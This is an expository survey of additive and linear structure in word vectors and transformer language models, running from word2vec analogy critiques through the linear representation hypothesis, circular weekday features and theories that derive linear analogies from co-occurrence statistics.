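Why does the starting word keep coming back? Rogers and colleagues suspected that offsets are too short to move it far. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that this can't be the reason, because in the skip-gram vectors that Google had released the offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The trouble is that they point in different directions. Leaving vector lengths aside, the score of the correct answer splits into three dot products:

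- w(Baghdad) · w(Iraq), the similarity of the starting word to the answer
- [w(England) − w(London)] · [w(Iraq) − w(Baghdad)], the similarity of the two offsets
- [w(England) − w(London)] · w(Baghdad), which is the same for every candidate

The analogy test is meant to measure the similarity of the offsets, but Fournier and colleagues found that the similarity of the starting word to the answer was nearly always larger. For vectors of length 1, "Iraq" scores higher than "Baghdad" only if the dot product of the offsets exceeds 1 − cos(Baghdad, Iraq). If the two offsets are equally long, this requires a cosine above 0.5 between them, or an angle of less than 60 degrees. Real offsets are rarely that close to parallel. The average cosine between offsets was about 0.3 even for inflections such as plurals and verb endings, the most regular group in BATS.

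A low cosine between offsets could still be meaningful if unrelated offsets had lower ones. But a positive cosine could arise even if the vectors didn't encode which capital belongs to which country. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points in roughly the same direction, including the one from England to Baghdad. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs within each relation and compared the true offsets with the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two true offsets are more nearly parallel than two shuffled ones, so chance level is 0.5.

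| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections (student, students) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (bake, baker) | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Dictionary relations (sofa, couch) | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Every group is above chance, so word vectors encode these relations as directions. The effect is strong for inflections, but for world knowledge, which includes capitals and male–female pairs, most of the apparent parallelism remains after shuffling. The best-known examples of vector arithmetic thus come from a group whose directions are barely more consistent than chance. These results are averages over ten relations, so individual relations may do better.

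### A test of the paraphrase theory

Allen and Hospedales explained analogies by paraphrases between pairs of words, but had tested this theory only on king − man + woman. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested it on BATS, using the same small corpus, text8, and a window of five words.

Fournier and Dunbar first tested the step from PMI vectors to trained word vectors, which the theory assumes is roughly linear. For each of the 10,000 most common words, they compared the trained vector with the one predicted by a linear compression of PMI, and the correlation averaged 0.64. They considered this possibly good enough and moved on to the paraphrases.

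Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory needs, such as "king" and "woman", occurred together within the window, so the rest could not be checked. Skip-gram vectors trained on the same text with the same window still reached normal scores on the analogy test. For each pair that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked all 100 million possible pairs of common words by how closely their neighbours matched those of the original pair. If paraphrases explain why the arithmetic picks out "queen", "man" and "queen" should be among the closest matches for "king" and "woman". In 29 of the 30 relations with enough data, the average rank of the predicted pair was in the millions.

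This is strong evidence that close paraphrases are not visible in skip-gram's training text, but weaker evidence about the language as a whole, because the counts are so small. When a context word occurs near one pair and never near the other, the paraphrase error for that word is infinite, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced it with a fixed value of about 34.5. They report that the exact value hardly matters. But nearly all of the average error lengths they found were between 100 and 210, and about 8 to 37 such context words would be enough to produce them. With so few observations, two pairs that would have identical neighbours given unlimited text could easily look different. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated this problem and restricted their theory to windows large enough for every term to be defined.

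The dependence errors, which have to cancel for the theory to work, were several times larger than the paraphrase errors. The same shortage of data affects the dependence errors.

None of this tests whether a sum such as "man" plus "royal" lies near a single word such as "king". Fournier and Dunbar compared word pairs only with other word pairs, so the theory of additive compositionality could hold even if its extension to analogies fails.

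### Testing sums directly

Naito and colleagues ran the kind of test that the 2013 paper lacked. They took two-word phrases whose meaning people had rated as following from their parts, such as "card game", and replaced each with a single token in a 2.1-billion-word copy of Wikipedia. After training, they added the vectors of each phrase's two words and counted how many words were at least as close to the sum as the phrase's own vector. That count is the phrase's rank, and 1 is the best. The choice of phrases favours addition because it leaves out cases like "Boston Globe".

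The summary score is the average of 1/rank over the phrases. Ordinary GloVe vectors scored 0.024, as if every phrase had ranked about 42nd. Subtracting the frequency-weighted average vector raised this to 0.107, equivalent to a rank of about 9. GloVe's share of phrases in the top 100 rose 3.5-fold, but from a low base. Skip-gram with negative sampling scored higher, at 0.251 with the unweighted average subtracted. Subtracting the frequency-weighted average instead raised its share of phrases in the top 10 1.7-fold.

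A score of 0.251 means that the phrase was the closest word to the sum in at most a quarter of cases. This score may understate how well addition worked. Naito and colleagues mention excluding the added words only in a different test, so "card" and "game" may have taken the top two places here. In that case, a rank of 3 or 4 in a large vocabulary would be an excellent result.

*The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling* (Mimno and Thompson, 2017) offers a possible reason why subtracting an average helps. It showed that skip-gram word vectors trained with negative sampling lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction, and that the context vectors point roughly the opposite way. Negative sampling causes this. Early in training, all dot products are near zero, so the k random words drawn for each real neighbour together push a word vector away from context vectors k times as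 hard as the neighbour pulls it closer. As k increased, the word vectors aligned more strongly with their average. GloVe, which doesn't use negative sampling, produced no such cone.

An invented example shows what a shared direction does to sums. Suppose each word vector consists of a shared part of length 1 and a part of its own, also of length 1, and that all of these are at right angles. The ideal phrase vector has the shared part once and both words' own parts. Compare three candidates for the closest word to the sum:

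| Candidate | Cosine with the sum | Cosine without the shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal phrase | 0.94 | 1 |
| Unrelated word | 0.58 | 0 |
| Unrelated word whose own part has length 0.2 | 0.80 | 0 |

The sum contains the shared part twice, which raises its similarity to every word, especially words with little meaning of their own. With real vectors, the differences between candidates are much smaller than in this example, so this distortion can change how they rank.

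Mimno and Thompson found that subtracting the average made little difference on tests of similarity between single words. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on one test and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on another. This is consistent with the gains for sums, because the sum of two word vectors contains the shared part twice, which a single word's vector does not.

Naito and colleagues' reason for weighting the average by frequency comes from the formula for negative sampling, w · c = PMI(w, c) − ln k. The average vector w̄ = Σ p(w) w contains the same ln k, so it disappears in the subtraction:

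(w − w̄) · c = PMI(w, c) − Σ p(w′) PMI(w′, c)

The remaining sum is the average PMI of the context word c with all words, weighted by word frequency. It is close to zero when PMI values are small, so the centred vectors are closer to the plain PMI values that Allen and Hospedales's theory requires. Naito and colleagues confirmed on text8 that the errors shrink for both skip-gram and GloVe, and that an unweighted average doesn't have the same effect.

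### OR and NOT

Naito and colleagues then asked which vector operation corresponds to OR. A word with two meanings, such as "case", occurs wherever either "box" or "instance" would fit, so its probability in each context is the sum of theirs. When PMI values are small, exp(PMI) ≈ 1 + PMI, and it follows that

w(case) ≈ [p(box) w(box) + p(instance) w(instance)] / [p(box) + p(instance)]

The predicted vector for a word with two meanings is the average of the vectors for those meanings, weighted by frequency. To test this, the researchers created 500 artificial ambiguous words by merging random pairs of words. For instance, they replaced both "apple" and "banana" with one new token in a copy of the corpus. Out of about 2 million vectors, the new token's was almost always the closest to the predicted average, with a mean rank of 1.012 for skip-gram and 1.000 for GloVe.

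The large contrast with "card game" suggests that the arithmetic itself is reliable. An invented word has exactly the mixture of contexts that the formula assumes, whereas a real phrase has it only if people use the phrase as its parts would predict.

The result also shows that sums can be ambiguous. If two words are equally common, their weighted average points in the same direction as their sum, so the vectors for "apple AND banana" and "apple OR banana" differ only in length.

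Naito and colleagues had to define NOT even though opposites have similar vectors. "Love" and "hate" have a cosine similarity of about 0.5, since people use both to talk about feelings. A word's opposite also depends on the category. The opposite of "mother" is "father" among parents, but "daughter" in the relation between parent and child. Naito and colleagues therefore first subtract the category's average vector, then look for the opposite in the reverse direction from the word.

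The evidence is a plot of the vectors for the numbers from −9 to 9, without 0. The vectors for 1 and 9 lie on opposite sides of the average of the positive numbers, but on the same side of the average of all the numbers, with the negative numbers across from them. The formula defines "not 9" as the average of all the other members of the category, so "not 9" always lies on the far side of the category's centre from 9. Whether a word's antonym also lies there would need to be tested on many antonyms.

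## Additive structure in language models, 2022 to 2026

Skip-gram gives "bank" the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank". Nearly all modern language models are transformers, networks that start with a fixed vector for each token (a word or a piece of one). Each layer then adds something to that vector, depending on the other tokens in the text. The resulting vectors are called activations, so "bank" has a different activation in each phrase.

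In its last step, a language model predicts the next token y with skip-gram's softmax. Its final activation h replaces the word vector, and an output vector c(y) for each token (called an unembedding vector in the literature) replaces the context vector. Unlike a word vector, h represents the whole text so far. Adding a vector u to h still multiplies the probability of each token y by exp(u · c(y)), up to rescaling, as adding word vectors does in the 2013 argument about AND.

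### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave this loose idea exact definitions. Their concepts are contrasts such as male–female or English–French, for which there are pairs of tokens that differ in only that respect. A direction v represents male–female if

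c(queen) − c(king) = α v

for some positive number α, and likewise for every other such pair. Since α may vary from pair to pair, the offsets must be parallel but needn't be equally long. Exact analogy arithmetic requires both.

The softmax formula connects this definition to what the model does:

ln [ p(queen | text) / p(king | text) ] = h · (c(queen) − c(king)) = α (h · v)

The sign of h · v shows whether the model gives the female or the male word in any pair the higher probability. Reading a concept off an activation in this way is called linear probing. Adding a vector u to h changes the log odds by α (u · v), which is the basis of steering. Park and colleagues also require that steering leave unrelated concepts unchanged, so that it can change "king" to "queen" without also changing the language to French.

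The model's predictions don't determine the angles between its vectors. Multiplying every c by an invertible matrix and every h by the inverse of that matrix's transpose leaves all the dot products h · c, and therefore all the predictions, unchanged, but it can change the cosine similarities between output vectors. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product", a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently.

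### Two claims about addition

The hypothesis usually comes with a further claim, that a whole activation is a sum of concept directions:

h ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each f is the strength of one concept in the text, and most are zero at any given moment. This is easy to confuse with additive compositionality, but neither implies the other. The activation for "hot dog" could be a perfect sum of directions for food, meat and street stalls without being anywhere near "hot" plus "dog". Conversely, if every word had a random vector and every phrase had the sum of its words' vectors, additive compositionality would hold perfectly although no direction stood for a concept. (Even without this confusion, the name covers several ideas. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family".)

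Two widely used methods rely on concepts adding up inside an activation. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training minimises

|h − Σ fᵢvᵢ|² + λ × (number of non-zero f's)

where λ sets how strongly to favour short sums. The dictionary can have many more directions than h has numbers, because only a few are active at once and a high-dimensional space has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one.

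The other method is steering, in which a researcher adds a multiple of a concept's direction to the model's activations as it runs. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey of such techniques, names the linear representation hypothesis as their theoretical basis. Steering relies on a vector having much the same effect whatever else the activation contains, but it doesn't depend on how phrases get their vectors.

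### The days of the week

Not every concept fits on a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, grouped similar dictionary directions from sparse autoencoders for two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. One group spanned a plane in which the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, with day number k near

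(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Months form a circle too. Engels and colleagues treat the two coordinates as separate concepts only if some rotation makes the parts statistically independent, or if the parts don't occur together. On a circle, one coordinate determines the other except for its sign, so they are not independent. Engels and colleagues also changed the activations in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found evidence that these models use the circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

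This is a counterexample to the strong claim that every concept is a single direction. It is compatible with the claim that activations are sums, because the contributions can come from planes as well as lines. Engels and colleagues propose revising the hypothesis in this way.

The circular arrangement has held up, but its interpretation has changed. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether points on the circle between Monday and Tuesday have a meaning, such as "late on Monday". In Llama 3.1 8B, mentioning a time of day moved a weekday's activation around the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at a train's departure time by at most about a minute, while an equally large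 push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

When a prompt left two days possible, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of them, so uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. This arguably brings the weekdays closer to the original hypothesis, since each day has its own direction from the centre and the distance along it reflects confidence. But seven directions in one plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so the days are still not seven independent concepts. Gupta and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Sheridan Feucht and others as evidence that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculations.

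### How well sums predict vectors

In *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) used the same test of additivity on old and new models. Each item in their data had a list of attributes. They held out one item and used the rest to fit a vector for each attribute, so that each remaining item's attribute vectors summed as closely as possible to the item's own vector. They then added the attribute vectors for the held-out item and compared the sum with its actual vector. As a control, they repeated the test with the attribute lists shuffled among the items.

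For word2vec, the items were 278 words and the attributes were their roots and suffixes, so the predicted vector for "weightily" was the sum of the vectors for "weight", "-y" and "-ly". The average cosine similarity between the predicted and real vectors was only 0.44. This was higher than in every shuffled run, but the prediction error was just 9% lower than in the best shuffled run.

For sentences, they used 2,458 requests to a dialogue system, such as one for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark. The attributes were 47 concepts, such as location and genre. They averaged the vectors of all sentences with the same combination of concepts, which left 90 combinations to predict:

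| Model | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | In top five | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI embedding model | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

SBERT is a network based on BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that produces sentence vectors. "In top five" is how often the real vector was among the five closest to the prediction. Llama 2 has the highest cosine but the lowest success at finding the right combination, because its vectors are all fairly similar to one another.

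The sentence scores look far better than the word score, but the tests are hardly comparable. Averaging about 27 sentences per combination removes most of the effect of individual wording. Newark and Boston also share the label "location", so the sums combine concepts rather than words. The sentence results therefore support the claim that concepts add up inside a vector, but provide little evidence about additive compositionality.

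Guo and colleagues also conclude that additivity steadily increases as BERT trains. Their own table is less clear. The fifth column below is a further calculation from their figures, the margin over the shuffled cosine as a share of the largest margin possible (1 minus the shuffled cosine):

| Training steps | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Margin over shuffled | Share of possible margin | In top five |
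|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.02% | 2% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.772 | 13.8% | 47% | 55% |
| 40,000 | 0.877 | 0.772 | 13.6% | 46% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 0.920 | 0.832 | 10.5% | 52% | 55% |
| 1 million | 0.955 | 0.915 | 4.3% | 47% | 44% |
| 2 million | 0.954 | 0.909 | 4.9% | 49% | 48% |

The rise in cosine from 0.88 to 0.95 after the first 20,000 steps supports their reading, as does the two-thirds fall in prediction error. However, the raw cosine can't be the right measure, because it is highest in the untrained network, whose vectors are nearly identical. The margin over shuffled labels falls from 13.8% to 4.9%, but this isn't good evidence that additivity declines, because the largest possible margin shrinks as the shuffled cosine approaches 1. Measured as a share of that possible margin, additivity appears within 20,000 steps and then stays at about half.

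In the last column, the untrained network finds the right combination 44% of the time, as often as it does after a million training steps and well above the roughly 6% expected by chance. This complicates every interpretation of the results. Presumably, sentences about the same concepts share many words, and even an untrained network preserves some of that overlap.

### Plain addition on compounds

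Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, tested something closer to the 2013 finding. They took 8,956 compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hotdog", and obtained separate vectors for each compound and its two parts. Then they compared six ways of predicting the compound's vector from w₁ and w₂:

- addition, w₁ + w₂
- weighted addition, αw₁ + βw₂
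- multiplication, entry by entry
- dilation, which stretches one vector in the direction of the other
- ridge regression, which predicts each number as a weighted sum of all the numbers in both vectors, while keeping the weights small
- a neural network with two hidden layers

| Cosine with the real vector | Google | Mistral | OpenAI | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.852 | 0.854 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
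| Weighted addition | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.609 | 0.891 |
| Multiplication | −0.038 | −0.042 | 0.001 | −0.610 |
| Dilation | 0.854 | 0.856 | 0.607 | 0.891 |
| Ridge regression | 0.922 | 0.914 | 0.767 | 0.932 |
| Neural network | 0.865 | 0.854 | 0.673 | 0.932 |

Ridge regression did best, with an average score of 0.868 across the three newer models. Plain addition averaged 0.772, or 89% as much. That is a good result for addition, which has nothing to fit, while ridge regression learns over a million weights even for Google's vectors. BERT's high scores mean little, because its vectors for unrelated compounds are also very similar. Nagar and colleagues measured how well the scores for addition were separated from the similarities of random pairs, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.29 for BERT and about 0.82 for the others.

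Addition worked just as well on invented compounds such as "zoodough", from which the researchers infer that compositionality comes from the architecture of these models rather than their training data. That doesn't follow, since a model could learn from its training data how to combine parts and then apply this to new ones. Spelling could also explain the result, because "zoodough" contains "zoo" and "dough", so the model may receive nearly the same tokens for the compound as for its parts. The 2013 vectors had no such overlap, because "Volga River" was a single token.

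### Directions from independent attributes

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) proved that concepts become directions in a simplified setting where hidden concepts generate the text, and that this doesn't depend on the network's architecture. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) derived word-vector analogies from co-occurrence counts.

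In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as female or not and royal or not, and every combination of attributes is a word. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest version, where both values are equally common, sharing attribute k multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + sₖ, and differing in it multiplies the chance by 1 − sₖ. The number sₖ is the strength of the attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

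PMI(i, j) = Σ ln(1 ± sₖ)

with a plus for each attribute that the two words share and a minus for each one in which they differ. Now give every word a vector with one entry per attribute, equal to +√γₖ if the word has the attribute and −√γₖ if it doesn't, where γₖ = ½ ln[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)]. The dot product of two such vectors is their PMI, apart from a constant that is the same for all pairs.

With invented strengths of 0.5 for gender and 0.8 for royalty, the vectors are:

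| Word | Female | Royal |
|---|---|---|
| man | −0.74 | −1.05 |
| woman | 0.74 | −1.05 |
| king | −0.74 | 1.05 |
| queen | 0.74 | 1.05 |

King − man + woman gives (0.74, 1.05), which is exactly "queen".

Real word vectors are compressed, and the best compression of a table keeps its leading eigenvectors, the patterns that account for most of it. In this model, each leading eigenvector of the PMI table is a single attribute, positive for the words that have it and negative for the rest, so about d dimensions are enough for perfect analogies. A table of the ratios without the logarithm also contains patterns for products of attributes. One of these would group "queen" with "man" because "queen" has both attributes and "man" has neither. Such patterns introduce errors into the arithmetic. In tests on Wikipedia, PMI gave more accurate analogies than the ratios.

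The model also explains a puzzling 2020 result. Hsiao-Yu Chiang and others found that analogies such as king − man + woman still work after removing every sentence that contains both the male and female words of such a pair. Suppose there are eight attributes and hence 256 words. The table has 65,536 entries, and deleting every pair that differs only in gender affects 256 of them, or 0.4%. The other entries still show the gender pattern, since "king" still appears with other male words more often than "queen" does. As the vocabulary grows, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of words, but the disturbance grows at most with the square root of that number, so the word vectors hardly change. Korchinski and colleagues confirmed on Wikipedia that accuracy fell very little. For the same reason, their theory doesn't require "king" and "woman" to occur together, a requirement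 that was a practical problem for the paraphrase theory.

But this theory of analogies doesn't extend to plain sums. In the table above, "king" plus "woman" is (0, 0), which is neutral in both gender and royalty and far from "queen". A sum like "woman" plus "royal" could work only if "royal" had no gender, but the basic model gives every word a value for every attribute. It also gives each word only one meaning, a limitation that Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge.

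### From months to language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, replaced yes-or-no attributes with continuous ones, such as the time of year. They found that how often two months occur together depends mostly on the interval between them. January and March therefore occur together about as often as June and August, and each row of the months' PMI table is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are the strongest, and the sine and cosine that complete one cycle per year put the months on a circle. Years, which don't repeat, form an open curve.

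The predicted shapes closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. So the circles that count against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis seem to have the same origin as the straight lines that support it. The months still formed a circle after Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months, because seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" carry the same information. Their proofs cover only word vectors, so the evidence for language models is the match between predicted and observed shapes.

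Nava and Wyart (2026) found in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree (an owl is a bird, a bird is an animal). They proved that, given this relationship, the leading eigenvectors should separate large branches, such as plants and animals, before small ones. Word2vec vectors and the output vectors of Google's Gemma 2B both fitted the predicted pattern much better than shuffled words did.

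Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* that the step from "animal" to "bird" should be at right angles to the "animal" direction, so that a model can change the kind of animal without changing whether something is an animal. Nava and Wyart got nearly the same right angles from co-occurrence alone, which offers a simpler explanation. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such right angles appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. However, Nava and Wyart's right angles disappeared when they assigned the parent categories at random.

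None of these theories describes what happens during training. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, tracked the cosine between two offsets for the same concept, such as king − queen and man − woman. A value of 1 means that the concept has a single direction. For a simplified network that learns two concepts, they proved that the cosine ends at

(1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

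where νₓ and νᵧ measure how strongly the two concepts interact in the inputs and in the targets, relative to the concept's own effect. If both are 0.25, the final cosine is 0.6. It reaches 1 only if the inputs or the targets contain no interaction at all, so one should expect imperfectly parallel offsets even after unlimited training. Under common conditions, the cosine also rises above its final value before falling back to it. More training can therefore make a concept less linear, although BERT's falling margin is a different measure and doesn't confirm this.

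Yang and colleagues also proved that two common types of nonlinear function, which networks apply between layers, cannot increase positive alignment. They tested this on Gemma 4 with 80 translated word pairs, such as "man" and "hombre", for each of 18 language pairs. Removing the nonlinear function from the last block made the offsets more parallel for all 18 language pairs, but made linear probes only about one percentage point more accurate on average.
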